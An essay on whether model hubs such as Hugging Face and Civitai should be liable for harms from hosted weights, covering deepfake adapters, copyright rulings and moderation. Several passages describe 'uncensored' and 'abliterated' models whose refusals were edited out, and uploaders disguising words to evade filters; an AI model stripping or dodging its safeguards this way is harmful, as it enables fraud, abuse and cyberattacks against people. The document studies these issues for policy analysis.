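# Should model hubs be liable for harm done with the weights they host?

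## What a model hub does and what it means to hold it liable

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to download. Hugging Face, the largest, hosts many kinds of models, including ones for text, images, speech and translation, while Civitai specialises in models that make pictures and video. Companies, universities and hobbyists build on these models, but some downloaders use them to make sexual images of real women, commit fraud or attack computers. Victims may never learn who these downloaders are, and the uploader may be an anonymous hobbyist who can't afford to pay damages. The hub is an identifiable company, and the question is whether it should also be legally liable for the harm.

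Lawmakers have rarely addressed hub liability directly. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that the European Union's main laws on online platforms and on AI largely overlooked hubs and left them to govern themselves. The debate therefore draws on older legal ideas: immunity for websites, duties that begin with a complaint, liability for knowingly helping a wrongdoer, and liability for defective products. How well each idea fits depends on what the file contains, who uploaded it and what the hub did with it.

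### Weights, adapters and copies

A model's weights are a file of learned numbers that standard software uses to run the model. During training, software adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, until the model's outputs are good enough. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Others publish the weights, which are then called open. Anyone can download open weights and run them on their own machine, beyond the developer's control. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, notes in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that the most advanced open models typically come with licence restrictions. But the developer has little means of enforcing a licence on a machine it can't monitor.

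Many of the models people upload are modified versions of someone else's. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill et al., 2024) describes the two most common ways of modifying a model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to improve it at some task or change its behaviour, which can include removing its safety protections. Quantization compresses a model so that it runs on smaller hardware while keeping nearly all of its abilities. The compressed copy is usually uploaded by someone other than the original uploader.

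Fine-tuning can also produce an adapter, a small add-on file that is cheaper to make than a full fine-tuned model. It adds one subject or style, such as a particular face, to an existing model. The most common type is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter works only when the user loads it alongside the full model, and the user often also types a trigger word that the adapter's maker has tied to the face or style. Adapters matter for liability because an adapter for one woman's face has very few uses, while a full model has thousands.

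### From developer to victim

Several uploaders can offer versions of the same model on a hub. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 117,000 downloads, and a compressed version by another group, ISTA-DASLab, with 1.38 million. Two other uploaders offered versions with the refusals removed, one labelled "uncensored" and the other "abliterated", a hobbyists' word for editing out whatever inside a model makes it decline requests. The abliterated version was also compressed, so its uploader was both a modifier and a repackager.

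Suppose someone builds a chat application on that copy, a customer uses it to write messages posing as a bank, and a pensioner loses her savings. The chain now runs from developer to modifier, repackager, hub, application builder, user and victim. Listing the hub only once understates its part, because the modifier and the repackager each typically fetch the model from a hub and upload the result to a hub. The same company may therefore have handled the file three times before any user saw it. Stalnaker and colleagues add that real supply chains branch and even loop, since developers train new models on the output of old ones.

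When many parties are involved, each may leave the problem to the next. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), published on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal and a supporter of open weights, proposes assigning responsibility according to what each party controls. In his account, developers control training and release, product builders control what data and tools the model can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. A repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on files and which access restrictions it offers. He would therefore make distributors answer for provenance and file integrity, which is a modest burden. But his list omits that hubs also rank models, illustrate them, run them and take money for doing so. On his own principle, each of those choices could carry responsibility too.

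### What a hub does besides storing files

Search and ranking affect which models people find. Hugging Face lets visitors filter by task, size, licence and the program they want to use to run the model at home. Of the 30 models on the first page of that October trending list, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. A victim's lawyer would say the hub was promoting these models. The hub would reply that a formula ranked them based on what users were already downloading and liking.

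Each model also has its own page, where the uploader may post a model card describing what the model is for and where it fails. On image hubs, the uploader may also post sample pictures. These pictures complicate the question of the hub's liability, because a sexual picture of a real woman can be unlawful regardless of how a court treats the weights.

Hubs also make models easier to run, which became an issue in one early dispute. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's far-right "politically incorrect" board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it, deploy it with one click or try it in a "playground" on the site. Gorwa and Veale recount that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first offered to keep the weights up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the playground and the one-click deployment. Staff later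 blocked access altogether. The first offer is more instructive for a lawyer because Delangue treated storing a file and helping amateurs run it as separate acts with separate justifications.

With hosted inference, the hub also runs the model on its own machines and gives the user the output. Partnership on AI notes that a host can then monitor how people use the model and enforce its terms, while monitoring may be infeasible once someone has downloaded the file. Civitai offers image generation on its site and, according to API Evangelist's *Civitai* entry, a directory listing, will also train an adapter for a user. A hub that does both for the same image has done much more than distribute someone else's file.

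Gating restricts downloads by requiring users to log in, accept terms or get approval first. The hub can set these conditions, or an uploader can set them using the hub's tools. Gating takes honest users some time and leaves a record of who downloaded the file.

It also matters whether a hub earns money from the abusive file itself or from unrelated customers, because profit from a particular wrong can count against an intermediary in a way that general advertising income may not. Hugging Face sells deployment and charges by the hour for hardware on which users run applications. According to NeuronFeed's *What is Civitai?*, Civitai runs bounties and has a credit system called Buzz, which is used to pay for generation and reward model makers.

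Some hubs collect models themselves rather than just passively hosting what users upload. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) report in *Monet*, a survey of eight image-model hubs, that SeaArt copies files from other hubs onto its own platform, while CivArchive mostly lists models and links to copies elsewhere. SeaArt therefore chose to host the files it copied, and CivArchive may have only a link to delete.

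### How large the hubs are

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He gave the figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced a $12.93 billion purchase. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). By late October the site's own counter showed 3,192,960 models, up from a little over 300,000 in August 2023.

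Civitai's size is harder to measure. For *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) gathered more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from the site, which they call the most active platform for open image models. API Evangelist says it hosts over a million files, but that count includes several kinds of component. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai moved its mature content to a separate site, Civitai.red, in April 2026, largely under pressure from payment processors. Smaller image hubs include TensorArt, Shakker and the Chinese LiblibAI. GitHub, built for program code, also hosts models.

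No staff could examine three million models by hand, but downloads are concentrated in a small number of them. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring report on open-source AI that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. A duty to inspect only the popular files would therefore take little work and cover about half of downloads. But it would do little for a woman if a man who knows her downloads an adapter that contains her likeness and has only a dozen downloads.

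### The vocabulary of liability

Holding a hub liable means letting an injured person sue it and win compensation or a court order to stop. For some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, the state may also prosecute the hub. Liability differs from regulation, which sets duties in advance, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The details of the terms below vary by country.

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. If the law forbids making a certain image and the hub's machines make it, the victim can at least argue that the hub itself broke the law. Secondary liability is liability for helping, inducing or profiting from a wrong that someone else commits. Courts usually also require a further link to that wrong, such as knowledge of it or the power to stop it.

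Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her loss. Buytaert makes a useful comparison with bars, which in many American states can be liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who then causes harm. But bar staff deal with the customer face to face and can see his condition, while a hub seldom has any direct contact with the people who download from it.

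Strict liability does not require proof of fault. The seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, however careful the seller was, but the victim must still prove the defect and the injury.

A safe harbour is a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for what its users upload, sometimes on conditions, such as removing unlawful material promptly after a complaint. If a hub falls outside the safe harbour, a case against it can go ahead, but the victim still has to establish one of the grounds above for the hub to be liable.

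### Intended, realised and potential use

Like courts, a hub's moderators have to judge models, and they do it daily. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three ways they might do so. Moderators can look at intended use, which is what the uploader made the model for, judging by its title, description or model card. They can look at realised use, and step in once they learn that somebody has misused the model, whatever its maker intended. Or they can look at potential use, which is what people could or probably would do with a model of these abilities, and how bad that would be. Gorwa and Veale compare the three to legal tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

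The first two comparisons are close. The third holds in one respect, since a hub judged on potential use could be at fault without any bad purpose or knowledge of an actual misuse. But a moderator who weighs how likely and how serious a misuse would be is doing roughly what a court does in a negligence case. Under strict liability, a court would hold the hub liable for the harm without weighing either factor.

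Intended use is the easiest of the three to judge because the evidence is on the model's page. To judge realised use, a hub has to monitor what happens elsewhere or weigh reports from people who do. To judge potential use, it has to predict what people could do with software when even the software's makers do not foresee all its uses. Hugging Face's 2023 content rules combined two of these tests. They restricted sexual content "used or created for harassment", which covers both realised and intended use.

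### Four example files

Four invented files, each close to something that hubs carry or could carry, pull these tests apart.

File A is an adapter that reproduces the likeness of a named private woman. Its uploader trained it on photographs from her social media accounts and posted it with sexual previews. Wang and colleagues found that some people who make models of online content creators openly describe training them this way, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved thousands of such models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. Anyone who opens the page can see what file A is for. Does the hub owe the woman compensation from the day the page appears, only after she complains, or not at all? Does the answer change if the hub also ran the adapter for paying users?

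File B is a general language model that someone has modified to remove its refusals, like the abliterated copy of DeepSeek's model. Its page advertises the removal but doesn't mention any crime or victim. Both a researcher testing safety methods and a fraudster might want it. If a fraudster uses it, the question is whether the hub, by hosting a model with that label, helped him or was careless towards the people he cheated.

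File C is an unmodified general-purpose model that its developer uploaded with ordinary documentation. Months later, a stranger uses it in an attack on a hospital's computers. The hub's staff didn't know about the stranger or the plan, but they all knew that a model good at writing code can help an intruder. It is unclear whether this general knowledge should affect the hub's liability and, if so, what the hub should have done differently.

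File D is a model that can reproduce parts of its training material, such as pages of a novel still in copyright or illegal images of children. Models memorise some of what they train on, and Gorwa and Veale note that a hub may not discover this until the model is in wide use, because the hub often can't see the training data. The uploader may not know either. Unlike with the other files, people first dispute whether the hub is storing the novel and the images at all, or only a file of numbers from which someone could recover them.

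## What hosted weights are used for, and what a hub can see and stop

Files like A and B are common on model hubs. Researchers can count them because uploaders usually describe what a model is for. How people use a model after downloading it is much harder to study, since this happens on their own machines. The available figures therefore count files, downloads, requests and applications rather than victims.

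### Image models

Wang and colleagues made the broadest count of image models advertised for harmful purposes. They searched eight hubs for 99 keywords based on the hubs' own rules and found 42,906 candidates. They then used GPT-5 to check each model's title, tags, description and sample pictures, first to confirm that the model turned text into images and then to classify whether its page advertised a harmful service. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models, the most popular of which had 19 million downloads. Two human experts labelled a sample of 500, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 90% of the time.

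"Harmful" here means that at least one of seven hubs bans or restricts the service, so the count includes a great deal of lawful adult material. About 76% of the models were for sexual content and 38% for infringing intellectual property, often by copying fictional characters (a model could fall into both groups). The largest subcategory, sexualised poses and props, had 17,499 models, yet only three of the seven hubs restrict it. The subcategories that matter most to victims were much smaller, with 935 models offering the likeness of a real person and 1,105 offering sexual depictions of minors. Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately, so the number of distinct models was lower than the total.

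Likenesses of real people were far more common before Civitai banned them in May 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "celebrity" up to December 2024. They had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. Uploaders used the tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. In a second sample, from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labelled models by hand and found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

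A download doesn't show that anyone made a sexual image. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any themselves. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". We can infer little about intent from those low figures, because Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual sample pictures of real people but didn't clearly prohibit the models. Uploaders who wanted to keep a model online had good reason to avoid describing it explicitly.

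Civitai could have used its own data to identify most of the adapters that imitate real people. Wagner and Cetinić found that 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters they collected, about 15%, carried the site's "person of interest" flag. A company that stores such a flag can't easily argue that it didn't know which files imitated real people, though it could still argue that it didn't know which ones people were abusing.

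Civitai also let users post "bounties", which offered its Buzz currency for a model or image made to order. In November 2023, soon after bounties launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described at least one request for the likeness of a private person with no significant online presence. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, later collected 4,847 public requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 48% were for adult material and 323 were for a real person's likeness, in 289 cases a woman's.

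Only 24 of those 323 requests were openly explicit. That is probably an undercount, since the AI model that sorted them refused explicit images, so the researchers had to give it the text alone. Civitai displays a notice on some requests for real people, which limits the results to non-sexual images and offers the person depicted a way to have the request removed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice missing from 41.7% of the explicit requests, but that is only ten requests. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, yet such requests were still on the site when they wrote their paper, which is stronger evidence of weak enforcement.

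The same is happening with video models. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a few open video models account for most of the adult variants on Civitai and an archive of its files. Their search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive imagery returned more than 29,000 models. That count is a weak measure of abuse because the terms included "girl" and "realistic", and they accept that a match doesn't establish a model's purpose.

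### Language models and cyberattacks

The real counterparts of file B are language models modified to stop them refusing requests. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs reports finding 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. More than 1,000 accounts produced the originals, and most had published a single model, while three accounts made 52% of the copies.

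10a Labs then searched GitHub for software built on these models and found 1,643 applications. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest groups overall were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document-processing programs (16%).

These numbers are less reliable than Wang and colleagues', because GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass and no human checked a sample. The malicious label also doesn't show that anyone used the application. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that many had almost no audience. The ambiguous majority also makes it harder to sue over file B, because much of the demand for such models may be lawful.

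There is less evidence about file C, the general-purpose model that a stranger uses against a hospital. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators on GitHub, but all of them used or recommended models with their refusals removed. The count also covers only what developers built, so it doesn't show who was attacked with these tools.

A hospital suing a hub would have to show which model the attacker used and where he got it, but an intrusion may not leave a record of either. He might have rented a model from a company that runs it on its own servers instead of downloading one.

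### Civitai in April and May 2025

Civitai had been the main source of adapters for generating likenesses of real people since 2022, and critical press coverage had led to only limited changes. Payment companies then forced a much larger change within about a month.

Civitai introduced its first set of new rules on 23 April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as well as pictures of guns pointed at people. It allowed models of real people to stay, but stopped their makers from earning money on them and made the models harder to find.

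These concessions weren't enough, and in May the company announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. When users asked why the April rules hadn't solved the problem, Civitai replied that the processors had decided it was "still outside their comfort zone". It would keep the rules because specialist payment companies had required them before they would begin talks.

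On 22 May, Civitai banned every model or image based on a real person, famous or private, even if the picture was innocent (*Policy Update*, 2025). It said this was a condition for continuing talks with payment partners and gave itself until the end of the week. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, noted that Civitai also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe, so the payment companies weren't the only cause. By October, Civitai was taking cards again on a separate site focused on non-adult content (Civitai, 2025).

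The ban removed adapters made for abuse, but also ones that people had made of themselves and ones useful for satire. 404 Media put the number of deleted models at 50,000 or more, higher than either earlier count, probably because uploads had continued into 2025. The episode is good evidence that a hub will act quickly when its income is at stake. It also suggests that a hub under that pressure will delete lawful files rather than examine them one by one.

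### Where the files went

Copies spread in two waves. The first came on 24 April 2025, the day after the first new rules, when a large number of Civitai models appeared on a site that archives them. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but so many entries in a single day may mean that the archive imported them in bulk, rather than that thousands of uploaders moved. On Civitai itself, the number of new models that met the study's definition of harmful barely changed at first, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

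Civitai users organised the second wave by hand. In May, they gathered on the chat service Discord to save models of real people before the deletion, and some shared software for uploading them to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the 50,000 or more that were deleted. The share that survived must be higher, since the reporter could find only the files that the archivists had listed, and people also keep copies on their own machines. Even so, the ban probably made most of the files harder to get.

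Wang and colleagues give two figures for persistence across all kinds of harmful image model. Of the 23,947 models they studied, 40.76% were mirrors of models on other hubs, but this includes all 8,318 entries on the archive site, which exists to list models from elsewhere. Without the archive, the share falls to about 9%, which is a minimum because the researchers could count only mirrors disclosed on the model's page. They also found that 997 of the archive's entries (11.99%) remained available after a ban. These are about 4% of the full collection.

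Language models also persist through repackaging. One of the three largest repackagers in 10a Labs' data disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting it, along with 936 compressed models. 10a Labs says copies of these models survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many. In another case, a company that sells access to uncensored models commissioned one from a hobbyist, and other people then made 73 repackaged versions. A complaint about the original wouldn't by itself have removed any of those versions.

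### What a hub can learn about a file

A moderator who opens a weights file sees only numbers. She can't search them for a woman's name, and no line in file C mentions hospitals. So most of what a hub knows about a model comes from the material around the weights, starting with the model's page.

A hub could check every upload's page with software similar to Wang and colleagues' classifier. In the experts' sample, the classifier found about 94% of the harmful labels, but about one in eight of the labels it assigned was wrong. A hub that deleted files automatically would delete many by mistake, so people would need to review the flagged files first. Uploaders can also evade such a system. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names contained disguised spellings of sensitive words. Four uploaders filled their model cards with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that filters on stricter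 platforms would remove unauthorised copies.

People train adapters on captioned pictures, and the training software often stores the captions as readable text in the finished file. Wagner and Cetinić looked for these captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Many of the captions came from automatic taggers trained on an anime site, so the terms don't establish that the training pictures showed real children. They would still justify a closer look, and a hub could easily check every upload for them. Many files contain no captions, so this check would catch only some of the models that warrant review.

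Hashes are the best way to find exact copies. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and identical files always produce the same one. 404 Media used hashes to trace the models on Hugging Face, where the uploaders had given them names like "LORA" and "Test model". Wagner and Cetinić supplied a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and the reporter looked these up on the archivists' site. If hubs shared such lists, as Wang and colleagues recommend, each could block a file that another had banned. But any change to a file changes its hash. A compressed copy of file B would not match the original, so this method would miss nearly all of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs counted.

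Lineage, the record of which model someone started from, can fill part of that gap. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 92% of the image models were listed with their base model, and 10a Labs could identify the origin of about 94% of the repositories it studied. After removing a model, a hub could use these records to look for others derived from it. Lineage helps little with an adapter like file A, because the base is usually a general image model that thousands of harmless adapters also use.

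A hub would often learn more about a model's purpose by reading its page than by running it. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of their harmful models and the 18 general models they were built on with the same 34 prompts, and an AI judge scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The specialised ones averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own speciality, or 3.49 with their trigger words. The difference is small because general models also produce harmful pictures when someone asks for them. With a model like File D, a tester also can't freely check whether it reproduces illegal images of children, because making such an image is itself a crime in many countries.

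According to its documentation, Hugging Face also scans every uploaded file for malware and runs an additional check on pickle files, an older format that can run hidden code on the computer that opens it. These scans protect the person downloading the model. They would pass file B, because a model that writes convincing fake bank messages doesn't harm the machine it runs on.

A hub gets far more information when it runs the model on its own servers, and it can refuse to generate a particular picture. After an earlier 404 Media investigation, Civitai began blocking prompts on its own image generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter caught some names and missed others, and a list of celebrities would not protect the private woman in file A.

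Hubs depend on reports for everything else, and reports work best when the victim knows that a file exists and can find it. A woman who searched Hugging Face for her own name wouldn't have found an adapter called "Test model".

### Hugging Face's moderation record

Hugging Face has acted when a model attracted attention. The maker of GPT-4chan, for example, had publicised it himself, so the company didn't need to detect it. The company has also removed a model of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Removing models of politicians is harder to justify under a general rule, because people have good reasons to imitate them. 404 Media noted that two of the files from Civitai depicted Vladimir Putin and could in theory serve to mock him.

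Outsiders who have studied Hugging Face's rules disagree about whether they prohibit models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that all the models of real people they found there probably broke it. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found nothing that explicitly banned such models. It did find a rule against sexual content made without consent, but an adapter may produce no such content until a user asks for it. The policy may have changed between the two readings, or the two may have disagreed about whether a model counts as "content". Either way, an uploader could reasonably claim to be unsure whether the rules allow a model of a real person.

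Enforcement was limited even where the case for it was fairly clear. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of identifiable people on Hugging Face in December 2024, about a tenth of the number they found on Civitai with the same method. The 5,000 re-uploads came a few months later, and Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate them. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed online for nearly five months despite several requests. They cite 404 Media, but its story appeared only about two months after the ban, so the five-month figure must rest on later evidence.

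Among the archive site's Hugging Face copies, Wang and colleagues found 3,820 files from their harmful category, stored in 942 repositories belonging to just 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty or missing model card, and Hugging Face had labelled fewer than 12% as unsuitable for all audiences. Two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files. Many of the files are probably lawful adult material, and missing model cards are common on Hugging Face. But a folder of nearly 10,000 undescribed adapters is unusual enough for a simple automatic check to find, and it would give a moderator a reason to compare the files' hashes with those of files deleted from Civitai.

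### Availability and convenience

A hub can contribute to harm in two ways. It may supply a file that the wrongdoer couldn't have got or made otherwise, or it may save him time, money or effort on something he could have done anyway. Removing the file prevents the first kind of harm, but it prevents the second only if the extra trouble makes him give up.

Much of what hubs add seems to be convenience. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could train an adapter from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Ghosh and colleagues found that the average payment for adult commissions on Civitai's request market was $6, so someone without the skill could often have the work done cheaply. Yet most people don't make their own models. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity models that others downloaded nearly 15 million times. People may not need a suitable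 computer either, because some companies run models for customers. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the models they studied to such services.

Applications built on uncensored language models show a similar pattern. According to 10a Labs, developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as a program that installs models with a single command became well established, and before the supply of modified models surged from about 89 new originals a month to 338 after November. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation mattered more than supply. The timing supports that, but AI coding tools were also making every kind of application easier to build in 2025, and 10a Labs didn't compare these projects with ordinary ones.

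Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles reduce abuse even when determined people can get around them. They cite research on film and music piracy, which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. This supports the general idea, but the figure doesn't apply here because it measures people switching to legal copies, and a man who wants a sexual image of a colleague has no legal version to buy. He will either give up or keep looking. Kamachee and colleagues' better argument is that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who are more likely to give up.

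How much it helps to remove a file from a hub differs between the example files. An adapter for a famous actress may have dozens of substitutes, so deleting one does little to protect her. The private woman in file A may have only one adapter made of her, and a classmate or colleague who can't train another depends on the hub for it. File C is available from its developer and many other places, so removing it from one hub would hardly affect the attacker. File B is in between. Any single copy is easy to replace, but a hub that acted against the few accounts that do most of the repackaging would make such models noticeably harder to run at home.

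A hub can also make a file harder to find or use without deleting it. It can leave the file out of search results, refuse to run it on its own machines or make users request access before downloading it. Civitai tried a version of this in April 2025 with models that depict real people, hiding them from casual visitors and no longer paying their makers. A month later, payment companies forced it to remove the models altogether.

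## Whether a model file is content, a copy or a tool

The laws that apply to a hub depend partly on what kind of thing a model file is. Legislators had posts, pictures and videos in mind when they wrote the safe harbours for hosts. Product liability applies to things that companies sell, and some criminal laws apply to tools made for committing a crime. If the file is a copy of someone's work, a company that stores or distributes it may infringe copyright even if nobody runs the model.

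Hubs and their users have disagreed from the start about whether a model is content or a tool. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". The content policy the company issued two months later listed models as "technical" content. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model can be both, since it may contain material from its training data and people can use it to do things. The answer may therefore differ between files on the same hub, and between laws that apply to the same file.

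### Memorisation and reconstruction

A model has memorised a passage or picture if someone can get the model to reproduce it almost exactly. Researchers test a language model for this by typing the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether the model continues with the original words. Gorwa and Veale cite research which found that GPT-J, the open model that Kilcher turned into GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data.

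Gorwa and Veale use the term "semantic reconstruction" for output that conveys information from the training data in a new form. Examples are a picture in a living artist's style, a person's voice saying sentences they never said, and a biography that combines facts from several websites. No single item in the training data matches the output, so removing duplicates does little to prevent it.

Gorwa and Veale compare a model that has memorised material to a compressed file. A ZIP archive of a novel looks like gibberish until a standard program unpacks it, yet hardly anyone would treat it differently from the novel. If the law treated them differently, people could legally exchange abuse images by compressing them. They conclude that a host may be liable for a memorised work if people can extract it under conditions that meet "some threshold of simplicity".

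The comparison with an archive fails in several ways. An archive has a list of contents and unpacks to the same files every time, whereas a model has no such list and is usually far too small to hold everything it was trained on. A model also needs a prompt, which may itself contain much of the copied work. If a user pastes in half a chapter and gets the next sentence, little of the chapter came from the file, but if he types only a song's title and gets all the lyrics, nearly all of them did.

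How easily a work comes out of a model depends on the user's settings as well as on the file. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software then picks one. Suppose a song has 200 tokens and the model gives the correct one a 99.9% probability every time. Software that picks at random according to these probabilities will produce the whole song on about 82% of attempts. At 99% per token the figure drops to 13%, and at 50% the song will practically never appear. If the software is instead set to pick the likeliest token every time, any probability above 50% per token produces the exact song on every attempt.

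### The song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by delivering them to users.

The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that they also noted the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". The court read "reproduction" broadly under EU law, so holding the lyrics only as probability values still counted as reproduction.

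OpenAI also relied on an exception that lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis). Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted this exception for copies made while preparing training data. The court did not extend it to the training itself, because lyrics that stay in the finished model no longer serve any analysis.

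Copyright experts disagree about the ruling. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the main objection, which is that a model stores information in tiny pieces and assembles them only when a prompt arrives. That describes semantic reconstruction well but is less convincing for a memorised song, because an archive also holds pieces that a program has to reassemble. If a short prompt reliably reproduces the whole song, the pieces already determine the text. Förster (2026) notes that some German scholars agree with the court on this point.

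The order bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, Hogan Lovells reports. This is the most important part of the order for hubs, because storage is their basic service. By the court's reasoning, a German server holding file D holds a reproduction of the novel, even if nobody ever prompts the model. But OpenAI trained and ran its own models, so the court didn't have to consider a company that only stores someone else's file. A hub could also invoke the EU's safe harbour, which protects a host until it knows about the unlawful material.

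The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found infringement where the model reproduced songs in response to "relatively simple prompts", a threshold close to the one Gorwa and Veale had suggested. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing six works in the model and stop offering that model in Germany.

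That order shows why takedown works poorly for models. A video site can delete one infringing video and leave the rest, but a hub can't cut one song out of a weights file. Unless the developer supplies a corrected version, the hub has to remove the whole model, even for lawful uses. The OpenAI ruling was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

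A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a seemingly opposite result. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training the image model Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs without permission. The training took place abroad, so Getty relied on a British rule against importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy".

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted the first half of Getty's argument. She held, in a judgment on the National Archives website, that an article doesn't have to be a physical object. An electronic copy stored in the cloud can qualify, since authors would otherwise lose protection whenever people trade copies electronically.

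Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argued that the model qualified because its developers had copied photographs to make it. Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. She relied on a 2004 case about a memory chip that was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

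The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. In London, both sides accepted that the weights didn't store the photographs, so Smith didn't have to decide whether a model that had memorised a work would be an infringing copy. The Munich judges found that the lyrics were in the model. Under Smith's test, file D could well be an infringing copy, because it would contain pages of the novel and an infringing copy needn't be a physical object.

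Smith also found, in case a higher court disagreed with her, that each download by a British user would count as an import if the model were an infringing copy. This matters to hubs because Stability had distributed several versions of the model through Hugging Face, and British users may have downloaded them millions of times. Using Stability's own hosted service would not count as an import, because the servers were abroad and no copy of the model entered the country. Under this rule, offering a model for download carries more legal risk than running it for users on servers abroad, even though running a model usually involves a company more deeply than storing it.

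Nobody asked Smith to rule on Hugging Face's own liability. The rule applies only to a company that knows, or has reason to believe, that it is dealing in an infringing copy. The evidence before her of Stability's knowledge included staff messages about watermarks in the training data and a letter from Getty in January 2023. A hub seldom sees how a developer trained a model, but a copyright owner can send it a similar letter.

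On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would affect hubs far more than the Munich rulings do, because any model trained on unlicensed copies, possibly including file C, might then be an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing.

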